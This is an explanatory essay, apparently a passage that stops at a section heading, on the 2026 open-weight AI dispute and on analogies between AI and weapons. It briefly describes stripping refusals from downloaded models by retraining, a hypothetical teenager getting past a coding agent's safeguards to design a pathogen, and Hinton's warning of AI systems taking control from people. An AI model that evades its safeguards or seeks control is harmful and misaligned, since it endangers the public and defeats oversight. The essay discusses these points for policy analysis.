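# Comparing AI Capabilities to Weapons, and the Argument over Distributing Them Widely

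## What is in dispute and what the words mean

The debate over distributing AI widely is about who should be able to use the most capable AI models, and on whose terms. People who want those models tightly controlled often compare them to weapons. They argue that society wouldn't give every citizen a rocket launcher, and so shouldn't give every citizen an AI system that could do similar damage. Their opponents answer that someone always holds that control, and that if only a few companies or governments held it, they would have power over everyone else. They support wide access as a way to keep that power in check.

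An AI model that finds software flaws better than most human experts could help a hospital's engineers fix a hole in their records system, or help a criminal gang break in through it. The developer or the government can decide who may use such a model, or the developer can publish it for anyone to use. In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, offered its cybersecurity model Mythos to a handful of partners through a programme named Project Glasswing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a similar consortium named Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had started to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. The report relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies'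 releases.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model's outputs become useful. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and uses the weights to do a series of calculations on them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can therefore run the model without repeating the training, which is the expensive part.

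A developer can keep the file to itself and let people use the model through its servers, which is called hosted access. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can log what people ask, refuse some requests, cap usage, close accounts or retire the model. The developer can instead publish the file, which makes the model an open-weight model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines such models as ones whose weights are publicly available for use, inspection and fine-tuning (further training on new examples), without the full training code or data. Because the full code and data are not included, "open weights" is a more exact term than "open source", though many people in the dispute use the terms interchangeably.

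The most important difference for control is that nobody can recall or monitor weights that other people have downloaded. Developers rely on safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that are supposed to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't affect a copy running elsewhere, and the copy's owner can retrain it until it stops refusing. If a developer learns three months after release that its model is good at breaking into power stations, it can cut off all hosted access the same afternoon. But if it released the weights, it can only take down the download page, and existing copies will keep working.

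Both sides accept that developers lose control of model weights once they are released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands", as NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* recounts. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but its corporate signatories disagree with Amodei about what follows from this.

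A developer also cannot reverse the decision to publish a model's weights, whereas one that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Meta did roughly the latter in 2026. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, it declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model on safety grounds and afterwards pledged to open a version of it.

The line between open weights and hosted access is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. Many customers use open-weight models through a hosting company without downloading the weights. The host can monitor requests and refuse them, although a customer it turns away can still download the weights and run them elsewhere. Hosted access can also come with little oversight. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, promises a private mode for personal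 AI agents in which even Meta cannot see the user's information. A developer that cannot read requests has given up much of its ability to monitor them, although it can still switch the service off. Broad distribution therefore covers both open weights and hosted access that is available to the general public with few limits.

### Dual use, misuse and diffusion

Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. In either case the model produces a description of a weakness, which a defender uses to write a repair and an attacker uses to write a break-in tool. The same is true in biology, where, as Zuckerberg acknowledges in his essay, a model that helps scientists design drugs could also help someone design a harmful compound. A developer cannot simply remove the harmful uses, because two people can type the same request and differ only in who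 they are and what they do next, which the model often cannot determine.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. If a model instead behaves in ways its user did not want, researchers treat that as an alignment problem. Amodei mentions both when he lists the risks of open weights. The comparison with guns and rocket launchers fits misuse much better, because those weapons have no aims of their own.

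Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others. The quickest route is to publish a model's weights, but thieves can also copy the weights of a closed model, and rivals can develop an equivalent independently. Another route is distillation, in which a developer asks an existing model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over what he described as covert, industrial-scale distillation by Chinese firms. TechRadar, which quotes him, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI denied the practice. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, keeping a model closed limits who has the capability today, but it is unclear how long that limit will last.

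The remaining term, concentration of power, means that a few people or institutions control a capability and others cannot check them. People on both sides of the argument over open weights worry about this. Amodei's post for Anthropic on open weights puts a version of it first among his fears: authoritarian governments that build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret, and he has the Chinese army in mind. Zuckerberg also fears models that outsiders cannot get at, but he is thinking of his competitors. He regards leading AI laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves as the most dangerous scenario for human control over AI.

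### What "democratising" AI can mean

Advocates of wide distribution often speak of democratising AI, and the word covers at least three different things.

Calling AI "democratic" can mean that many people use it. Zuckerberg promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people, and if he delivers, AI will be democratic in the sense that television is.

It can also mean wide ownership of the means to build AI: chips, data centres, training data and skilled staff. Open weights only partly achieve this. A university that downloads a model can keep, study and change it, and no supplier can take it away, but the university still cannot build the next model. The signatories of the industry letter seem aware of this gap, since they ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools.

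It can also mean public control, where the people AI affects have a say, through law or through institutions that answer to them, in what developers build and release.

Any of these three senses can be met without the others. A company could give an excellent assistant to everyone on Earth and still decide alone what it does, what it costs and when to withdraw it. *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, a commentary on the site Serious Insights, argues against Zuckerberg that "access is not power" and that a personal agent from one of the world's largest platforms does not amount to personal control over AI. A parliament could also vote by a large majority to forbid a model's release, which would increase public control but reduce public use. Meta's own reform fits none of the three senses very well. Zuckerberg writes that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence (AI beyond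 human ability) reaches the world, and he gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. That divides the decision among more people, but they are all inside a company that he says he controls.

So an argument that begins with wide use and ends with a check on power has a step in the middle that needs defending.

### The dispute in 2026

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, set off the public dispute. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Moonshot intended to give the weights away. TechRadar put the release on Monday 27 July. Chinese laboratories have practical reasons to publish weights. American export controls leave them short of advanced chips, and an interviewee named Chan explains in Scientific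 American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that a developer who publishes weights can draw on the computing capacity of every outside company that hosts them. Officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American firms using Chinese open-weight models.

The industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on Friday 24 July with 25 signatories, including the chip maker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the effort, while the software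 developer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft. The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and help defenders against cyberattacks. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign the letter. On 27 July it published Amodei's reply. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that such models are a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control but rejected its claims about safety. He proposed chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory testing instead of a ban.

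Zuckerberg's op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), ran in the Wall Street Journal the next day, 28 July. In it he wrote that the question of the age is "who will have access to" superintelligence (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). The long version, an essay of some 6,500 words in which he argues that safety rests on a balance of power, followed on 10 August. On the same day, Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, 2026).

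By the end of the year the argument in Washington was still unsettled, but it had shifted mainly to whose weights Americans should use. The administration had told leading developers over the summer that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, and a White House official reaffirmed its "strong support" for open weights, according to a Reuters report of 24 November in The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Officials were also weighing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, though as of 18 November they had restricted none, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Two Republican committee chairs in the House wanted to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, while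 giving American developers of such models more computing resources. On 1 December Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, to fill what one of its vice-presidents described as a gap in the market for an American one, according to CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*. Where a model comes from matters little for misuse, because an attacker can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

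Companies on every side of the dispute have money at stake. Open-weight models create customers for Nvidia's chips beyond the few big labs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to closed models, and Amodei grants that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Some participants, however, have no model to sell. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) says that it almost never agrees with Zuckerberg and has worked to destroy Meta's business structure, but it still backed him on open source as a defence against a future in which "oligarchs control everything". Commercial motives are a good reason to check each party's claims, but they don't show that any of those claims are false.

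### The claims to test

Three claims carry most of the weight in this dispute, and each could be true while the others are false.

One disputed claim is that AI is relevantly like a weapon. Almost anything resembles a weapon in some respect, so the dispute is over whether the resemblance is relevant. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic answers Zuckerberg by comparing AI to the dragons of a fantasy series, a superweapon that lets one family rule its world. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI, prefers the printing press, and in November he likened Amodei to Ottoman rulers who restricted it. The choice of comparison partly decides the policy, because states restrict access to weapons but free societies do not restrict access to printing presses.

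Another claim, the central one for Zuckerberg, is that wide access prevents domination. This requires both a large number of users and access that lets them restrain whoever holds the most power, including the companies that supply the AI.

Finally, both camps agree that spreading a capability helps attackers and defenders unequally, but they disagree about which side gains more. The letter's signatories and Zuckerberg expect defenders to gain more, and their main example is software. Amodei thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". His example is biology, where he fears that an attacker could work quickly and a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own examples, because the advantage may differ between software and biology.

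## What the comparisons to guns, rocket launchers and nuclear weapons claim

People who compare AI to a weapon argue by analogy, and the steps are the same whichever weapon they pick. They start with a rule that hardly anyone disputes, such as that private citizens should not have rocket launchers. They then need a reason for the rule, for instance that one person with a rocket launcher can kill a busload of people in seconds and has almost no peaceful use for it. Next they claim that advanced AI shares those features. If it does, the same reason applies to AI, and private citizens should not have advanced AI either.

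Someone can accept the rule about rocket launchers and still reject the conclusion about AI. AI might lack the features that justify the rule, or it might also have other features that outweigh them. Noah Smith, an economics writer, raises the second possibility in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, although he expects AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to become more powerful than any gun. He notes that a driver can commit mass murder by steering into a crowd, but the public may own cars because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. Even if the reasons for the rule apply to AI, enforcement that works for a bulky metal tube may fail for a computer file.

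### Three weapons, three rules

Rules differ so much between weapons that calling AI a weapon doesn't settle which rules should apply to it. Ordinary people in the United States and some other countries own rifles in large numbers, while other governments allow very few. Almost every government reserves rocket launchers for its armed forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nearly all the rest have promised by treaty not to build them. Comparing AI to a rifle might support licences and background checks while still allowing millions of people to have it. If AI is like a nuclear bomb, most governments shouldn't have it either, which is further than most people who use the comparison want to go.

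The line between a rifle and a rocket launcher depends mainly on how much harm one holder can do, weighed against ordinary uses such as hunting and sport. Smith instead argues that an American may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun because the state must be able to overpower any private force. Because this reason is about who rules, it would apply even to a weapon that never hurt a bystander.

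The rules for rifles also depend on more than the weapon's features. Owning the same rifle is ordinary in one country and a serious offence in another, because people weigh self-defence and public safety differently. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, imagines in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that someone gives all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns". This persuades only readers who already think that more guns make a society less safe, and American gun-rights supporters think the opposite. The rocket launcher, a common illustration with no particular author, avoids that disagreement because almost nobody campaigns for the right to own one. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who opposes broad AI regulation, instead compares the regulation to the weapon, writing that vague rules about "catastrophic risk" would hand a power-hungry leader a loaded bazooka.

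### Who has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and why

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024 that open-sourcing big models is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he had given up on slowing AI development and wanted regulators to stop companies from opening large language models. His reason was that bad actors can fine-tune an open model for all sorts of harmful purposes. That supports the comparison's point about easy access, but it doesn't show that open models are as destructive as nuclear weapons.

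Hinton had used nuclear weapons to make a different point in a 2023 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He said that everyone would lose if AI systems took control from people, as everyone would in a nuclear war. This gives rival countries a reason to cooperate, but it has little bearing on whether AI should be distributed widely.

Three weeks after Hinton's speech, two investors argued in public about open-source AI. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, partly because it had stopped publishing its work openly. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, defended the company, and Marc Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", referring to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires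 bicker* (Confino, 2024) recounts that he was thinking of an economic and technological war with China. He was therefore comparing the advantage that AI and the bomb give a state over its rivals, and wasn't worried about what a lone terrorist might do.

Andreessen wrote that if AI in 2024 were like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI would need strict staff vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. He thought its actual security was very weak and assumed, without offering evidence, that China was downloading the American laboratories' research every night. He then called the comparison absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". The demand for armed guards is a fair test of the analogy, since anyone who borrows one rule from the Manhattan Project should explain why the others don't apply. Khosla partly accepted the point and agreed that leading laboratories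 should get government help with security. The remark about maths is a much weaker argument. A bomb design is also mostly physics and maths, and governments keep it secret because of what people could build from it.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei criticised the American decision to let Nvidia sell China its H200 processors, which developers use to train and run AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In the fuller version in eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), the seller also brags that Boeing made the casings. Amodei was criticising a company that planned to invest in Anthropic, although chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His remark is about what one country sells to a rival, and it doesn't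 imply that he thinks the public should be denied access to AI models.

Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips, called the comparison "lunacy" in an interview that April, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang slams Dario Amodei's nukes to North Korea AI chip analogy*. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* reports that he later gave a reason. He said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors, and that he recommends them to his own children but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. This is a good argument that the processors are mostly peaceful products, but Amodei was worried about a rival power buying the most advanced ones in bulk, not about the graphics card in a family's computer.

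The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig makes a narrower comparison to nuclear weapons. Supporters of open models often say that publishing models will make them safer, as publishing code has done for software. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he replies that nobody tried to prevent nuclear annihilation by handing the bomb to every country. This one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that openness brings security, even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb, but it doesn't settle whether openness would make AI safer. Lessig thought the models of that time were unlikely to pose a significant risk.

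Other people who mention nuclear technology have its institutions in mind. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the American regulator that licenses nuclear power stations. Private companies run many of those power stations under inspection, so this comparison leads to a much milder rule than the comparison to bombs does. The journalist Derek Thompson argued to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that if AI really were like a bomb, a private company should not hold it at all.

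### Testing the analogy feature by feature

The nuclear comparison depends mostly on how much damage one user can do, which is hard to establish for AI. A nuclear bomb destroys a city no matter who sets it off. A model's user still has to turn its output into damage, for instance through a laboratory or someone else's computer network. Smith thinks agents will make this easier. In his scenario, an angry teenager gets around a coding agent's safeguards, tells the agent to design a deadlier form of Covid and has it find a laboratory that will post him a sample. This would require a laboratory that makes the virus without questioning the order, and Smith grants that nobody had yet used an agent as a weapon when he wrote.

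Past bioterrorist attacks have been less alarming than the scenario. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, points out that the median death toll is zero among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists. However, the median is a poor guide to the worst case, and the attackers didn't have an expert assistant.

The clearest difference between AI and a bomb is that a larger share of AI's uses are peaceful. Patel says a nuclear bomb "does one thing", while AI has thousands of applications across the economy. But a technology can have mostly peaceful uses and still be dangerous. The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of users who want to do harm, times the chance that the model lets one of them succeed who would otherwise have failed, times the damage from each success. If a hundred million people use a model and one in ten million of them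 wants to kill strangers, that is ten people. A model that can only teach them algebra adds little to the danger, but if it could give each of them a working pathogen, everyone else's harmless use would do little to make up for the damage.

Some AI capabilities also help defenders more than a rocket launcher would, since a rocket launcher doesn't protect anyone from rockets. For a model that finds software flaws, the size of that advantage depends on whether defenders repair the flaws before attackers exploit them, and on how many people install the repair.

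AI looks least like a weapon in how easily it can be copied. A model's weights can be duplicated in hours and don't wear out, whereas a factory has to build each rocket launcher separately and each rocket can be fired only once. Nageswaran writes in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world* that anyone can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on their own computer for almost nothing. Downloading the model does cost almost nothing, but the claim about running it is misleading. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the working memory of a home computer. A user would need a small cluster of expensive machines or a hosting company, though many smaller open models do run on a laptop.

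Nuclear weapons and AI have partly similar physical bottlenecks. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) compares the advanced chips needed to train a large model with the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Few states could build such plants, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But every bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, while a developer needs large numbers of chips mainly once, to train the model, which can then spread without them. The chip bottleneck also eases over time because, on Patel's estimate, a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year.

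Nuclear inspectors can also tell civilian from military use more easily, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. The United States can therefore supply countries with reactor fuel on condition that they don't enrich it. Some countries separate plutonium for use in civilian reactors, so the distinction isn't perfect, but inspectors at least know what to look for. Klyman and Piliero find no such distinction in AI, where a tool that writes a firm's mass emails could just as easily write disinformation.

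Weapons are easier to trace when they are large and few. Reactors, centrifuges and teams of scientists are hard to move across a border unnoticed, and intelligence agencies have only a few nuclear states to watch. A person who downloads an AI model and modifies it at home attracts no such attention. But misuse of a closed model is easier to trace than misuse of many guns, because the model's developer can log requests.

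The last difference is that police can confiscate a rocket launcher, but nobody can recall model weights once they are released. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, accepts this but argues that people overrate the ability to withdraw access. A laboratory can withdraw access only from its own customers, he says, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". That may be right about foreign intelligence services, but it is doubtful about a petty criminal, who could well start by opening an account.

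Nuclear powers have permissive action links, coded locks that make a weapon unusable without authorisation, and the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union. AI developers have no equivalent, and Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has said that AI needs one. Klyman and Piliero support more sharing of safety technology, but a lock on an AI model would give little protection if a thief could cheaply retrain the model to remove it.

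### Differences that make AI harder to control

Only some of the differences between AI and a bomb favour release. AI's large share of peaceful uses and its value to defenders are reasons to release it. But AI is also easy to copy, hard to trace and impossible to recall once released, which makes it harder to control than a weapon.

*Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home from a battery and two pieces of glass. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then be destroyed by default, since some people would want to blow up cities and others would just want to see what happened. These imaginary bombs are more alarming than real ones because building them requires no scarce material. Whether open models belong in the same class depends on how much damage they let one person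 do, and we can't infer that from how easily they can be copied.

People draw opposite conclusions from weak control. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should worry less about locking AI up and more about how states behave with it. They cite the pledge that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and an American-Soviet agreement that limited dangerous manoeuvres at sea while leaving both navies their ships. Agreements like these bind governments, which have reputations and can retaliate against each other. Smith's teenager signs nothing. (Klyman and Piliero also want developers to assess risks in secure facilities before deployment, which would help in his case.)

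The other conclusion is that a step nobody can undo requires more care beforehand. Both conclusions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends largely on whether somebody else will soon release an equivalent model. If so, a developer that holds back gains little more than some time. Alexander estimates the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at about six months.

### Rival comparisons and what they leave out

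Patel compares AI to the Industrial Revolution instead of to nuclear weapons. He was answering writers who argued, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, that a government could never let a private company control something like nuclear weapons. He writes that industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and eventually the nuclear bomb, and that free societies responded by banning or regulating those particular uses, without giving the state command of every factory. He would treat AI the same way, by banning destructive end uses, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a person carried them out.

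He also thinks several companies will be able to build frontier models, so no single firm will be like a monopolist with a bomb. He says he would change his mind about private control if only one entity could build such systems and that entity might take over the world.

His history is persuasive about the economy as a whole but leaves out how societies handled the dangerous parts. As well as punishing people who used explosives or nerve gas, they restricted who could make and buy the materials. Industrial weapons also needed factories, which couldn't be downloaded like software, and usually armies, so a ban on their use only had to cover a small number of large organisations.

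In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. They distinguish new AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's decisions to adopt those products. Each stage takes time, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They want policymakers to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

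The argument about slow adoption fits hospitals and banks, which have to buy, test and insure a new system before they rely on it, but criminals face none of those delays. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it, while the case for restriction is mostly about unlikely but very harmful outcomes. The electricity comparison supports open weights less than it seems to, because most people get electricity from a regulated supplier that meters their use and can cut them off, which is closer to hosted access.

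The Not Boring newsletter essay *AI is Oil, Not God* compares AI to another commodity, oil. Its writer thinks people's views of open weights depend on whether they see AI as a useful material that multiplies everything we do or as a supreme being that may subdue humanity. He prefers the first view. This choice leaves out the case that matters most for a comparison with weapons, in which a person does harm with an AI that has no will of its own. Oil is also a poor model of wide distribution, since a few states hold much of it and a barrel can be burned only once. As evidence that open models are safe, he suggests that Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wouldn't support them if they had seen something frightening. But he has just explained how nearly every company that signed the industry letter profits from open models.

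Comparisons with knowledge and tools are closer to how people use language models today. The forum discussion *just one sophisticated open-source LLM could wipe out everyone* includes the argument that encyclopedias, the internet and public education also make bad actors more capable, yet almost everyone still considers them worth having. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) compares a model to a general-purpose computer, since nobody can guarantee that either won't be used for harm. Countries also already tolerate the spread of tools that help others build weapons. Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph* observes that Americans would never sell a foreign adversary a nuclear bomb, yet the Chinese army runs Windows and Linux and trains models with PyTorch, a free software library from Meta.

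These comparisons hold up well for a model that explains what is already in textbooks. They are weaker for one that corrects a reader's mistakes or carries out the work itself, because an encyclopedia does neither. The comparison with Linux is also flawed because programmers can read Linux's source code and repair it line by line, while open models are much less open, as an article in Lawfare points out. An open model is a list of billions of numbers, and a reader can't spot a hidden fault in it the way a programmer can in source code.

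In an essay on AI policy, Amodei uses both of the rival comparisons, naming nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution as examples of how deeply a technology can change what governments have to deal with. The pairing is consistent as a claim about the size of the change, but it gives no basis for choosing a rule, because societies treated factories and bombs so differently.

### Four capabilities of one model

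The same model may be able to find software flaws, advise on work with pathogens, write persuasive messages and teach algebra. These abilities differ widely in the features that justify restricting a weapon. Nobody has measured most of these features, so the entries are rough judgements.

| Feature | Finding software flaws | Assisting pathogen work | Persuasion | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm one user could do | Theft and disruption, serious if the target is a hospital or power grid | Usually little, at worst an epidemic | Fraud or propaganda, larger when automated accounts spread it | Very small |
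| Peaceful share of uses | Large: programmers look for flaws in their own code | Large for biology in general, small for making a pathogen deadlier | Large: advertising, campaigns, health advice | Nearly all |
| Value to defenders | High if they repair flaws quickly | Some, through vaccines and detection, but slow | Unclear | Little direct value, though it trains future defenders |
| Physical bottleneck after the model's advice | None beyond a computer and a connection | Laboratory, materials and practical skill | Few, apart from access to an audience | None needed |
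| Chance of tracing a misuser | Often low | Higher if orders and laboratory work leave records | Low when accounts are fake | Rarely relevant |
| Nearest familiar comparison | Locksmith's tools | Dangerous samples in a secure laboratory | A skilled advertising agency | A textbook or a private teacher |

Copying and recall work the same way for all four, because they depend on the file that holds the weights, not on what the user asks for.

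Tutoring has almost nothing in common with a rocket launcher. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg promises that everyone will have a patient tutor with a doctorate in every subject. Meta has a product to offer, so this prediction may be too optimistic, but few people would want to ban even a mediocre tutor. Pathogen work is closest to a weapon in the scale of its worst case, but it requires a laboratory, which makes it easier to control at a later stage. Flaw-finding can be used for attacks or repairs, depending on who is doing it.

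A verdict on "AI" as a whole has to average over these, so it describes none of them accurately. Wroe notes that Zuckerberg argues a balance of power keeps people safe but makes an exception for biological threats. Wroe takes this as a sign that the strategy is unreliable for cyberattacks as well, but it could equally mean that the two fields need separate arguments. Alexander is willing to wait for a first small disaster before anyone restricts open models, but he has to defend this separately for hacking and bioterrorism. He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage and then a government crackdown, long before the internet collapses. He concedes that with bioterrorism the warning might never come, because attacks are rare and AI could become far more dangerous between one attempt and the next.

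*Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers, in which the decision to publish a model's weights depends on its demonstrated safety and on the risk in context. But a developer can't publish a model's tutoring ability and hold back its knowledge of virology if both are in the same file. It has to decide about the model as a whole, so the most dangerous ability it can't reliably remove may determine whether any of the others are released. This follows from Amodei's position that open-weight models are a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. According to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A developer might try to leave some knowledge of pathogens out of the training data, although a determined user could put it back by fine-tuning. The ability to find software flaws is even harder to leave out,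 because a model that is good at writing and correcting programs has already learned most of the skills required.

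## How wide access is supposed to prevent concentrated control

About ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that hardly anyone was asking how difficult the new weapon was to make. He thought the answer would decide who ruled. He wrote that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that when the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

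People could make muskets almost anywhere, so rebels could arm themselves about as well as a king's soldiers. Orwell credited the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex but cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians and Ethiopians could use them to fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Later weapons were so costly that, by his count, only five states could fight a large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected two or three super-states with atomic bombs to agree tacitly not to use them on each other, and to threaten only people who couldn't retaliate.

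People who borrow Orwell's rule may overlook how he qualified it. He thought a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as the strong have no answer to it. He also wrote that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might equally have returned the world to barbarism. He based the rule on a few centuries of history and expected exceptions. The bomb has been an exception, at least within countries. The United States, Britain, France and India have all had it for decades and still hold elections.

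In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), applies Orwell's question to language models. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to him like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build such a model. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that language models would be more like muskets, since more developers could build them and useful ones had become small enough to run on local computers. He suggests watching whether training remains a huge project like a particle collider, whether people can run the models they want on their own hardware, and whether open models stay healthy.

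Stanley thinks that whether a technology concentrates power depends partly on how people govern and design it. Broadcast television suits despots, but democracies limited the danger with independent control and free-speech rights. Photocopiers helped Soviet dissidents, but manufacturers can make them print a hidden mark that identifies the machine. In his worst case, which doesn't require superintelligence, everyone relies on models from a handful of companies. Those companies could subtly filter what people learn, shut out users whom officials dislike and record what everyone asks.

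### Howard's argument against licensing

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument about AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argues that if AI progress stalls, licensing is an unnecessary nuisance, because ordinary liability law can deal with misuse. If AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, licensing determines who holds it.

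Howard thinks nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, so he expects regulators who want such a guarantee to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service. The company's staff would keep the full model, which they could fine-tune, study and use to build a better one, so their advantage would grow.

Howard argues that everyone else would look for other ways to get the full models. Some would steal the weights through bribery or blackmail. Large firms and governments could train their own models, which he estimated would cost roughly $100 million, and ambitious people would look for jobs at places that had the full models. Licensing would therefore mainly exclude honest people who were not very rich. He would rather give everyone the full models, regulate risky uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He compares this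 to the Enlightenment idea of trusting everyone with education and the vote.

Howard's argument depends on theft being neither very easy nor very hard. If models are very easy to steal, restrictions won't concentrate power for long, and if they are very hard to steal, restrictions will also keep them from many criminals. Howard would presumably answer that the ruthless get the weights well before the public does. That is plausible, but it makes the laboratories' security more important than he allows. He also thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

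### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

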